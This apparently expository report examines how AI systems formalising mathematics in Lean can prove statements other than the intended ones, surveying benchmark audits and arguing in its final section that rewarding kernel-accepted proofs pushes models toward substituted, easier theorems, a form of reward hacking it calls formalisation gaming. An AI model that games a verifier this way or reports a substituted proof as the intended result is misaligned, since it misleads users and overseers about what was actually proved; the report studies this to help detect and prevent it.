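# Literal correctness and intended meaning when AI systems formalise mathematics

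## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves open

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. The program checks the proofs mechanically. Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate mathematics from ordinary language into such a formal language. Its main attraction is speed. Min, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that people spent a year and a half formalising the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among large numbers. An AI-assisted project formalised a sharper version in three weeks, though it could build on a library that already contained most of the background.

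A theorem can pass a proof checker and still differ from the one that was intended. The *intended statement* is what the person who posed a problem or stated a theorem meant, including any unstated conditions. The *formal statement* is the sentence in the formal language that the program checks a proof against. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the intended one. Otherwise it is a *misformalisation*, whether a person or a program wrote it.

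### The kernel's guarantee

The idea of a fully formal proof is older than computers. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, uses a definition that goes back to David Hilbert, in which a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements of the forms "A" and "A implies B". Mathematicians accept this as the official definition of a proof, but as far as Nesterov knows, none has ever submitted a paper that follows it. Even a modest argument would be far too long if written out in full.

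Proof assistants take over most of that labour. In Lean, the user states a theorem, which becomes a goal, and then applies tactics, small programs that break the goal into simpler ones. A tactic for induction, for instance, replaces a claim about all whole numbers with a claim about zero and a claim about the step from n to n + 1. The tactics build a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The kernel, a small core of the program, then accepts or rejects the proof term. According to the Lean Language Reference, the official manual, the kernel does nothing else, and a faulty tactic does not endanger the system's soundness because the kernel checks every tactic's output. Tactics and the AI systems that choose them can therefore be as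 elaborate as their developers like.

When the kernel accepts a proof, this establishes only that the proof derives the formal statement from the stated axioms, given the definitions used. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, the computer scientist Robert Pollack (1997) split the problem of believing a formal proof into two questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can check whether a string of symbols is a correct derivation, but Pollack argued that it cannot check whether the derived formula means Fermat's Last Theorem, because that requires comparing a formal statement with an informal one. Lean's developers take the same position in the Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof*, where they explain that Lean can show that a statement has a proof but not that the statement is the intended one.

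Even the check a machine can perform depends on a correct kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar found a flaw through which a maliciously written program could make the Lean kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones, according to the Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Kumar had published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that relied on the flaw; the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of it, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The standard defence against such flaws is to run the same proof through several independently written kernels. This doesn't catch a misformalisation, because every kernel receives the same formal statement and can correctly accept a proof of it even when it isn't the intended theorem.

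### Placeholders, axioms and definitions

A Lean user who has not yet proved a step can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the step and checks the rest. This is useful for planning, since a team can lay out a long proof as a chain of lemmas and fill them in over months. `sorry` uses a special axiom that supplies a proof of any statement. Users can also declare their own axioms, and a false one, such as 0 = 1, makes every statement provable.

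Neither device is necessarily visible at first glance. Lean's editor puts a blue double check mark beside a proved theorem even if the theorem depends on a lemma that contains a `sorry`. To check for both devices, a user can run `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem uses, directly or through its lemmas. For a finished proof, the list should contain at most the three axioms that Lean supplies for ordinary mathematics. The first makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. The second picks an element from any nonempty collection. The third makes related objects equal once a user has decided to count them as the same, as with 1/2 and 2/4. Any other axiom on the list means that the proof has a gap or depends on an extra assumption.

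No such command exists for definitions. A formal statement uses names like "continuous" or "prime", and each name stands for a definition that uses further names. Suppose a file defines `Prime` so that it holds of every positive whole number. The sentence "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" then looks like Goldbach's conjecture, one of the oldest open problems in number theory, but can be proved in one line by writing n as 1 + (n − 1). The kernel would correctly accept this proof, with no `sorry` and no added axiom, because the sentence is true under that definition.

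The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, give similar warnings. Anyone can write a complicated sentence and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Lean's notation is flexible enough that a user can redefine the natural numbers, or addition, and then prove a line that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, contains formal statements of both results that its maintainers have checked, and these serve as safe reference points. For any theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the mathematical claim.

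According to Pollack, the expert must read the outstanding assumptions, the statement, and every definition on which the statement depends, directly or indirectly. The expert can skip the proof and all the lemmas inside it, however long they are, which is why even an enormously long formal proof can convince people. But the remaining reading requires understanding, and a single misplaced word in the statement can mislead the expert.

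### One theorem, three formal statements

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, work through an example from first-year analysis. The extreme value theorem is usually worded like this: a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, and "attains its maximum" means that at some point of the set the function takes a value at least as large as at every other point. The wording leaves one condition unsaid, namely that the set is not empty. Let K be a set of real numbers and f a function from real numbers to real numbers. Here are three formal statements that a translator might produce, in mathematical notation in place of Lean code:

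- **Faithful.** If K is compact and non-empty and f is continuous on K, then ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).
- **Non-emptiness dropped.** If K is compact and f is continuous on K, then ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).
- **Quantifiers swapped.** If K is compact and non-empty and f is continuous on K, then ∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

Lean accepts all three as well-formed sentences. The faithful one has a real proof, which uses every hypothesis. The values that f takes on K form a compact set, so the set is bounded and closed. Since it is bounded and K is non-empty, it has a least upper bound. It also contains that bound because it is closed, so f attains its maximum at some point x in K.

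The statement is false without the assumption of non-emptiness. The empty set is compact and any function is continuous on it, so the remaining hypotheses hold, but the conclusion requires a point in the set. The statement therefore has no proof, and Lean would accept a proof of its negation.

The swapped version is true for a reason unrelated to maxima. It requires only that for each y there be some x, which may depend on y, with f(y) ≤ f(x), and choosing x = y proves this. The proof uses neither compactness nor continuity. For example, the function f(x) = x has no maximum on the open interval (0, 1), but the swapped conclusion still holds there. The swapped statement is weaker than the faithful one because it follows at once from it, while going the other way would require proving the extreme value theorem from scratch.

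The kernel accepts a proof of the faithful statement and a proof of the swapped one, and its response is the same in both cases. Someone who learns only that "the formalisation compiled and has a complete proof" cannot tell which of the two theorems it contains. The check does offer some protection, because the kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement, such as the one about possibly empty sets. But failure to find a proof is weak evidence that a statement is false, since it also happens with true statements that are hard to prove.

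To measure this, Mohammad and Sheikh took theorem statements from Mathlib's subject areas, used fixed rules to introduce errors into the formal versions, and flagged a translation whenever an automatic prover failed to prove it within a time limit. At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, this caught 62 per cent of the statements with a dropped hypothesis and 46 per cent of those with altered quantifiers. The example suggests the same order, because removing a hypothesis often makes a theorem false, whereas reordering quantifiers can make it trivial. Because the errors were made by rule, these percentages do not directly measure how often a translating model makes each kind. A proved statement can also differ from the intended one in ways other than these two.

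### Who writes the formal statement

The scope for such a substitution depends on what the AI system has to produce. Three tasks have similar names, and people often apply claims about one task to another.

In plain theorem proving, a person fixes the formal statement in advance and the system supplies a proof. Lean's tool for this is `comparator`. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file containing the statement, with a `sorry` where the proof belongs, and the system returns a file with the proof filled in. The tool checks that the statement and every definition it uses match exactly across the two files, that the chosen kernels accept the proof, and that the proof uses only authorised axioms. Lean's developers recommend it whenever a proof might be malicious, and the Lean Language Reference includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. Because the system does not control the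 statement, it cannot substitute an easier theorem. The person can still misformalise the theorem when writing the challenge file, and the manual lists human error there among the remaining risks.

Some systems receive a problem in ordinary language and write both the formal statement and the proof. The kernel checks the proof only against that formal statement, so a person has to read the statement to judge whether it matches the original problem. Software offers limited help with this. Min and colleagues point out that no sound automatic method exists for deciding whether a formal statement is equivalent to an informal one, and that people disagree about how much rewriting "equivalent" should allow even between two formal statements.

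Loose translations are acceptable as practice material for a theorem prover. Hubert and colleagues built AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, and needed far more practice problems than people had ever formalised, so they used a language model to turn about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. These translations did not need to be faithful, because a garbled version of a competition problem is still a definite statement that the prover can try to prove or disprove, and it learns something either way. In AlphaProof's main training, a separate model did the translating, so the prover could not make a problem easier by changing its statement. For the benchmark results, the team used problems that people had formalised by hand. Someone who wants the answer to one particular question needs a more faithful translation than training does.

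The most demanding task is translating a whole text, with its definitions, lemmas and arguments. The system may write hundreds of formal statements, and a person who specifies the final theorem settles only one of them. In areas that Mathlib does not cover, even the final theorem cannot be stated until new definitions are written. Min and colleagues give the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, whose participants had to formalise large parts of a new theory, condensed mathematics, before they could state their target theorem. If the purpose is to find out whether a written argument is right, the formal proof also has to follow that argument, and a different valid proof of the same theorem is not enough.

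Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how easily this last requirement fails. They gave ChatGPT-6 a true theorem, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof that used the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. In a companion example the written proof was right, and the model again returned a valid proof by a different route. Both answers succeed as proofs but are worthless as checks on the written arguments, because Lean accepted the model's proof whether the written argument was right or wrong. Bastounis and colleagues raise the same objection to the Lean code that OpenAI published alongside its written proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which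 describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They accept that the code shows the theorem is correct, but deny that it verifies the written paper.

### From a check to a reward

The kernel also affects how AI systems behave, because developers train them on its verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes the basic way to score a proof, which is 1 if the whole proof passes Lean's verifier and 0 if it does not. In a common method, the model writes a group of attempts at the same theorem, and the program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25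 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and that of the failures less probable. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Kim and Yun add partial credit for the individual tactics that Lean accepts before the first error, so that the model can also learn from a failed proof.

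*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) puts the basic reward in a formula. For a theorem statement x and a candidate proof y,

R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise.

In that set-up, x comes from a fixed collection and the model chooses only y. Suppose instead that the model receives a text t in ordinary language and has to write both a formal statement s and a proof y. If the developers keep the same check, the reward is 1 when y proves s, regardless of t. The faithful version of the extreme value theorem and the version with swapped quantifiers can therefore both receive a reward of 1, and the swapped version needs only a one-line proof. Developers can add a test that compares s with t, but the kernel cannot make that comparison.

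AI safety research describes two ways a trained system can fail to do what its designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the behaviour in its title as satisfying the letter of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system whose training reward was correct competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. An unfaithful translation that lets a proof go through where a faithful one would not have might be either of these or neither. This report calls it *formalisation gaming*, a term that describes an outcome and implies no motive. A model that swaps two quantifiers by accident and a model that training has pushed towards easy theorems produce the same file, and the kernel, which checks only the proof, accepts it in either case.

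## How a proved statement can differ from the intended one

Let I be the intended statement and F the formal one. If each implies the other, F is faithful. If not, F can stand in one of three relations to I. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, can serve as I in all three cases:

- F is *weaker* if I implies F but F does not imply I. An example is "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of at most four primes".
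- F is *stronger* if F implies I but I does not imply F. An example is "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two different primes", which is false, because the only way to write 4 is 2 + 2.
- F is *incomparable* with I if neither implies the other. An example is "every even number greater than 2 is the difference of two primes".

A *vacuous* statement is an extreme case of a statement weaker than the intended one. "Every even prime greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" is true because there are no such primes, so it follows from Goldbach's conjecture, as it does from any other statement.

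These definitions don't work for theorems if taken literally, because in ordinary logic any two true statements imply each other. "F implies I" therefore has to mean that I follows from F by a short argument that doesn't amount to proving I from scratch. *Fyan* (2026), which describes a system for formalising whole documents with AI, includes a similar rule for the model that audits translations. The model must judge the step from one statement to the other and ignore whether the theorem remains true.

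The relation between F and I determines what a reader may conclude about I once someone has proved or refuted F:

| Relation of F to I | If F has a proof | If F has a refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | I is true | I is false |
| Weaker | I remains open | I is false |
| Stronger | I is true | I remains open |
| Incomparable | I remains open | I remains open |
| Vacuous | I remains open | (impossible) |

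### Why the direction matters

A weaker F is easier to prove than I, since any proof of I also yields F and F may have much shorter proofs. A stronger F is easier to refute, since any counterexample to I also refutes F and F may have others. If a system gets credit only for proofs, it can gain from errors that weaken the statement, while errors that strengthen it make the task harder or impossible. If it can get credit for either a proof or a disproof, it can gain from both kinds of error. It could then appear to settle an open problem by translating it too weakly and proving the translation, or by translating it too strongly and refuting the translation.

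One such case comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems stated in Lean. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is about manifolds, which are spaces that look like ordinary flat space up close. The conjecture is that any manifold that shares certain features with the four-dimensional sphere must be that sphere. *h1* (2026), a paper on an AI prover, reports that one formal version omitted the Hausdorff condition, which requires that any two points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Mathematicians normally take "manifold" to include this condition. Without it, some strange spaces satisfy the hypotheses but are not spheres. A prover could use one of them to refute the formal statement without settling the conjecture itself.

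Questions without a stated answer create a similar difficulty. Suppose a problem asks whether some whole number n has a property P. As *Sage* (2026) explains, a translator who writes "there is an n with P(n)" has written a false statement if the answer is no. A translator might try to stay neutral by writing "either there is an n with P(n) or there is not", but a prover can then prove this in one line by citing the law of excluded middle. "Find all x with property P" has the same weakness if it is translated as "there is a set S that contains x exactly when P(x) holds". The prover can take S to be the set of all x with P(x), which proves the statement without working out which x have the property.

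Unprovable formal statements also lower benchmark scores, and statements that are too weak raise them. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, gave two provers 20 benchmark problems whose formal statements were provably defective. Neither prover solved any, because the statements had no proofs. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two. By contrast, repairing statements that had been too weak in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises, lowered the provers' pass rates. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, saw both effects when they corrected more than 300 of the 488 competition problems in miniF2F. Accuracy fell on the problems that the old versions had greatly simplified and rose on the 16 that had been unprovable. Because the two effects partly cancel, a benchmark's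 overall pass rate can look reasonable even when many of its statements are wrong.

### Hypotheses, conclusions and quantifiers

Most theorems have the form "if these hypotheses hold, then this conclusion holds". Adding a hypothesis weakens the theorem by restricting when it applies, while adding a conclusion strengthens it by asserting more. Dropping either one does the reverse of adding it.

People who audit formal statements can also misjudge the effect of a missing hypothesis. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class missing hypotheses among the faults that typically make a problem easier, but two of their own examples don't fit. In one, the task is to prove that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 midpoints between them. The translator left out the condition that the points are distinct, which makes the statement false, because all 997 could coincide. In the other, the translator omitted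 "finite-dimensional" from an exercise about linear maps on a finite-dimensional vector space, and the audit describes that condition as essential to the result. But the result holds in every vector space, by the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms. The formal statement is therefore a correct generalisation, and proving it also proves the exercise.

Added hypotheses are more troublesome in finished work, because the proof succeeds. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalise a textbook on the numerical solution of differential equations. The agents' version of Theorem 514A assumes a bound on the size of a certain matrix, which the book's version does not, and calls this hypothesis `h_norm_obligation`. In formal proof, an obligation is something that remains to be proved, so the name suggests that the agents assumed a step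 they had not managed to prove.

In the same project, the agents restricted a parameter. Theorem 550A is about n × n matrices of a certain kind for every n, and the agents proved seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7. All seven are true, but they don't cover n = 8 or above. A translator can restrict a theorem less visibly by choosing the wrong type for a variable. If the original theorem is about every integer and the Lean version is about every natural number, the Lean version doesn't cover negative numbers.

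A formal statement can omit part of the intended theorem. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases where equality holds. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that a widely used formal version contains only the inequality. A formal statement can also omit a condition on something that is claimed to exist. One exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p.) The formal version required p only to be a number. With p = 1, the subgroup that contains just the identity element qualifies, so the proof needs no group theory.

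Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem vacuous, and they can be hard to spot. A problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerned an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The translator expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. In Lean, 0 therefore counts as a period of every word, so no word could satisfy the hypothesis. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives the contradiction and concludes the theorem from it, without using anything about words. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

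A missing condition can have the same effect if it was inside a hypothesis. Another problem in the audit assumes that, for every positive n, the terms a_d add up to 2ⁿ when d runs over the divisors of n, and the goal is to prove that n divides a_n. The formal version left out "positive". Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the hypothesis states that the empty sum, 0, equals 2⁰, or 1. No sequence can satisfy this hypothesis, so the theorem is vacuous, although the audit lists the problem only as lacking a condition.

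Swapping quantifiers can also make a statement too weak or too strong. In the extreme value theorem, letting the point x depend on y made the statement trivial. The opposite swap makes the definition of continuity too strong. A function f is continuous at a point a if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of f(a) whenever x is within δ of a. If a translator puts "there is a δ" first, a single δ has to work for every ε. That forces f to be constant near a, so even f(x) = x would not count as continuous.

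### Definitions and axioms

A definition that doesn't match its name can cause any of these problems, depending on where the theorem uses it. Igor Rivin (2026), in *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark*, asked seven language models to formalise a theorem about equidistributed sequences. These are sequences of numbers between 0 and 1 where the share of terms in any interval approaches the interval's length. None of the models succeeded. The most common mistake was to compute the share by dividing one natural number by another, which in Lean discards the remainder. The share is then always 0 or 1, so it can't approach 1/2, and no sequence counts as equidistributed. Any theorem that begins "let x be an equidistributed sequence" would be vacuous under this definition.

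Some mistranslations are cruder, though Lean still accepts them. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists translations in which a model defined the problem's central concept as `True`, Lean's name for a statement that always holds. One of the models compared did this 14 times, and another produced 85 theorems whose conclusion was simply `True`.

A mistake in a definition can also change the meaning of the theorems that use it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that, while formalising a logic textbook, overlooked a condition at the end of a long definition of a proof system. The condition limits which variables one of the rules may use. Without it, the system can derive more formulas than it should, including invalid ones. A theorem that every derivable formula is valid would then be false, and a theorem that every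 valid formula is derivable would be easier to prove. The error surfaced because the agent repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem, though it couldn't tell whether the definition was wrong or the proof was just hard.

An extra axiom works like an added hypothesis that doesn't appear in the statement. If a proof of F uses an axiom A, the proof establishes only "if A, then F". The axiom may well be true. One benchmark file that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined declares as an axiom that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1. This is correct and takes one line of algebra to prove, but the file assumes it.

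Extra axioms are the easiest of these faults to detect, because `#print axioms` lists them. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu inspected 635 published proofs by two AI provers and found no `sorry`. Eleven of the proofs needed axioms that express trust in Lean's compiler, but none used any other added axioms. However, an automatic similarity score flagged 15.2 per cent of the formal statements of one prover's test problems as possibly mismatched with the originals.

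### Default values

Some mismatches come from Lean's conventions. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. Ordinary mathematics leaves 1/0 undefined, but Mathlib has to give it a value and uses 0. Likewise, the square root of a negative real number is 0, and so is 2 − 3 if the numbers are natural numbers. This causes no contradictions, because theorems that would fail at such points carry an extra condition. For instance, the rule that (x/y) · y = x requires y to be non-zero. The convention lets users write a fraction without first proving that its denominator isn't zero.

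Derivatives follow the same convention. The Lean community's Mathlib documentation page *The Fréchet derivative* defines the derivative as a derivative if one exists and as zero otherwise. The lecture slides *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) give the example of a step function H, which is 0 for negative x and 1 for all other x. H jumps at 0 and so has no derivative there, but Lean accepts a proof of `deriv H 0 = 0`, which most readers would take to mean that the derivative of H at 0 exists and equals 0. The correct formal version of that claim is `HasDerivAt H 0 0`, which is false for H because it requires the derivative to exist.

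Using `deriv` can make a theorem too weak if it appears in the conclusion, and too strong if it appears in a hypothesis. Take the theorem "if the derivative of f is 0 everywhere, then f is constant". If a translator writes the hypothesis with `deriv` alone, the step function H satisfies it, because H is flat on both sides of its jump and `deriv` defaults to 0 at the jump. H is not constant, so the formal statement is false. The translator must add the hypothesis that f is differentiable.

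Subtraction causes similar trouble. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark concerns two sets of whole numbers. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive. Because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N consists of 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and M is the same set without the 1. The intended answer is that M is a proper subset of N. The formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, where subtraction gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. So b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, and N becomes 5, 10, 17 and so on. M still contains 2, so N is now a proper subset of M and the formal statement is false. A reader who didn't know this convention would have no reason to suspect an error, because the Lean code looks just like the original formula.

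### How often audits find mismatches

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran 12 automatic checkers on 10,318 statements from 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks and obtained 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, raised for example when a checker cannot prove from the hypotheses that a divisor is non-zero. Division by zero accounts for 1,518 findings and subtraction of natural numbers for 796. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark by hand and found that 42 were real and 13 were false alarms. The total also counts some statements several times, because many of the 13 versions are copies or subsets of others.

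A smaller group of 398 findings comes with mechanical proof of a defect. Half of them, 199, are extra axioms in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems. Another 79 are counterexamples that show a statement to be false, and the rest include theorems with contradictory hypotheses. Excluding the axioms, there are about two certified defects per hundred statements. The true error rate must be higher, because no checker of this kind can detect that a translator has left out half the question.

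Most statements in benchmarks have not yet been proved, so some may be false, whereas a finished formalisation can contain a false statement only if it rests on a false axiom or a kernel flaw. If a translator makes random errors, some strengthening statements and others weakening them, and a prover then discards whatever it cannot prove, most of the surviving errors will be ones that weakened the statement. Rivin's test of seven language models gives an idea of the mix of errors before such filtering, because the models wrote only statements and put `sorry` in place of each proof. The failures included 118 missing hypotheses and 74 added ones.

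Rivin also examined Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic that writes both the statement and the proof. It attempted 823 problems from George Pólya and Gábor Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Rivin's *From 67% to 97%* (2026) reports that Aristotle produced a compiled proof without `sorry` for 97.6 per cent of them, or about 803, but that only 67.3 per cent of the formalisations, about 554, stated the right theorem. If all the correct formalisations also compiled, then about 250 of the complete proofs, or three in ten, proved a theorem other than the intended one.

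Some of these dropped part of the theorem. One problem states that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number on a two-pan scale in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that there is a way but omitted the claim that there is only one. In other cases, it never stated the main theorem. When asked to show how many solutions the equation ax + by = n has, it only defined the number of solutions and proved some lemmas. The missing third therefore includes unfinished work as well as altered theorems, and Rivin doesn't say how much of each.

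The figure also warrants some caution because Rivin uses it to promote a rival pipeline, with a stated accuracy of 97.4 per cent, and does not say who or what judged the 823 statements. In the test of seven language models, the judge was a language model. Two months earlier, Rivin's *From 2.8% to 100%* (2026) was much more positive about Aristotle. It reported complete success on 80 problems from the same book and credited the system with correcting faulty formalisations automatically. That success rate counted proofs that Lean accepted, and a system can also get a proof accepted by changing a faulty statement into a different wrong one.

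Meek and colleagues audited three projects in which AI agents had formalised long texts. RepoProver had formalised a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, M2F several hundred pages of analysis, and the researchers' own system, OpenMath, the textbook on differential equations. For each item, they gave a language model the original wording and the Lean statement without its proof, and asked whether each implied the other. If both implications held, the label was "faithful". If only the Lean statement implied the original, the label was "stronger", which the researchers accept as a sound formalisation. If the Lean statement didn't imply the original, the label was "different", which covers weaker, incomparable and vacuous statements.

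| Project | Items judged | Faithful | Stronger | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 82% | 1% | 18% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 73% | 2% | 25% |
| OpenMath | 95 | 54% | 4% | 42% |

The two outside systems' own papers had reported better results. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), the RepoProver paper, reports that the system formalised all 340 of its target definitions and theorems, with a manual check of selected key statements. Meek and colleagues judged a larger set of items, so their 18 per cent isn't a share of those 340. *M2F* (2026) reports that a human expert compared every theorem and lemma used in one of its main tests with the source text and found nothing to change. The disagreement over M2F is smaller than it looks, because Meek and colleagues had the source text for only 30 of their 1,864 items. For the others they used descriptions that M2F had written, so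 their 25 per cent mostly measures how often the system's code doesn't match its own comments.

A second language model, working from an English back-translation of the Lean code, labelled similar shares (19, 26 and 40 per cent) as "different", but the two models disagreed on about a quarter of individual items. Two of the researchers then checked 20 OpenMath items by hand. They agreed with all ten of the first model's acceptances and eight of its ten rejections. In the other two cases, the model had rejected a faithful statement because it misread a Lean convention.

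Those eight confirmed rejections gave the paper the three patterns it highlights: multi-part statements with parts missing, added hypotheses and restricted parameters. The abstract attributes these patterns to all three projects, but the hand check covered only OpenMath. The model also labelled at least one harmless change "different". The textbook's Theorem 523A assumes that certain matrices are positive semi-definite, and the agents proved the same identity without that assumption. The result is "stronger" by the researchers' own definition, but the paper calls the "different" label correct.

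## The case that rewarding checkable output produces substituted theorems

An audit of a finished formalisation counts the statements that differ from the intended ones, but it doesn't show why the system wrote them. One explanation is the training reward. If a system earns a reward whenever the kernel accepts its proof, and it finds proofs of easier statements more often, training will move it towards easier statements. This requires no intention to deceive, because training raises the probability of whatever earned a reward, which is sometimes a translation error that happened to make a theorem easier.

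### The payoff of an easier statement

Suppose a system receives a hard theorem in ordinary language and has to write both the formal statement and the proof. Suppose also that it finds a proof 5 per cent of the time when it translates the theorem faithfully, and 90 per cent of the time when it substitutes an easier one. If every accepted proof earns a reward of 1, the substitute earns 0.9 on average, 18 times the 0.05 earned by the faithful translation.

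Training on groups of attempts can amplify a single mistranslation. Suppose the system makes eight attempts at the theorem and, in one of them, mistranslates it into the easier statement. All seven faithful attempts fail with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent, and the substitute succeeds with probability 0.9, so the substitute is the only success in about 63 per cent of such groups. The average reward is then 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the substitute a weight of about +2.6 and each faithful attempt about −0.4. Training therefore makes faithful translation less probable and mistranslation more probable, so later groups contain more mistranslations. If the system never makes a translation error that eases the proof, however, training has no such error to reinforce.

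Developers can add a semantic judge, which is a language model that they ask whether the formal statement says the same as the original text. Let q be the probability that the judge catches a substitute, and suppose that a caught substitute earns nothing. The substitute then earns 0.9 × (1 − q) on average. If the judge never rejects a faithful statement, the faithful translation still earns 0.05. The two are equal when

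0.9 × (1 − q) = 0.05, or q = 1 − 0.05/0.9 ≈ 0.944.

The substitute therefore has a higher expected reward than the faithful translation unless the judge catches at least about 94 per cent of substitutes. If the judge catches 90 per cent, the substitute's expected reward is 0.09, almost twice the faithful translation's.

A penalty changes this a great deal. If the developers deduct 1 for every caught substitute, the substitute earns 0.9 × (1 − q) − q on average, and the judge has to catch only about 45 per cent. The required catch rate also depends on the difficulty of the theorem. The table keeps the substitute's success rate at 90 per cent and varies the chance of proving the faithful statement:

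| Chance of proving the faithful statement | Catch rate needed, no penalty | Catch rate needed, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.4% | 47.1% |
| 5% | 94.4% | 44.7% |
| 30% | 66.7% | 31.6% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 15.8% |

If there is no penalty for submitting a substituted theorem, the incentive to do so is strongest for the hardest theorems. When a system can't solve an open problem, submitting a substitute has a higher expected reward than attempting the original, as long as the judge sometimes fails to notice the substitution.

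A penalty can also discourage faithful translation, because judges reject some faithful statements. If the judge wrongly rejects a share f of them and each rejection subtracts 1 from the reward, the faithful translation earns 0.05 × (1 − f) − f, which is negative once f exceeds about 4.8 per cent. The system would then do better to return nothing, for a reward of 0, so a harsh penalty combined with an unreliable judge could train it to give up on hard theorems.

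In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested real judges on correct translations from two benchmarks and on wrong ones that a language model had produced by adding, removing or altering conditions and conclusions. DeepSeek-V3, a large open language model, caught the most errors. On the competition problems of miniF2F, it accepted 88.5 per cent of the correct translations and caught 98.6 per cent of the wrong ones. On the undergraduate exercises of ProofNet, the figures were 76.8 and 93.5 per cent.

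With the ProofNet figures and no penalty, the faithful translation in the example would earn about 0.038 and the substitute about 0.058. With the miniF2F figures, the faithful one would earn about 0.044 and the substitute about 0.013. So if the assumed proof rates were right, the same judge would be good enough for miniF2F's competition problems but not for ProofNet's undergraduate exercises.

These calculations treat q as fixed, but it would probably change during training. The wrong translations in the test came from a model asked to make errors, whereas training reinforces whichever errors the judge misses. A system can also trade ease of proof against the risk of detection. Suppose that dropping one clause of a theorem raises the success rate from 5 to 30 per cent, and that the judge catches this omission half the time. The altered statement then receives an average reward of 0.15, compared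 with 0.045 for a blatant substitute that the judge catches 95 per cent of the time. A good but imperfect judge may therefore push a system from absurd statements towards nearly faithful ones.

### Training with one check removed

Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of removing one part of a reward. Their method trains a model to write formal statements, each ending in `sorry` in place of a proof. A statement earns 1 if Lean accepts it as well formed and the judge finds it consistent with the original problem, and 0 otherwise. They trained on 859 problems in ordinary language. With both checks in the reward, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 4.0 to 26.2 per cent on ProofNet, where a statement counted as correct if it passed both checks.

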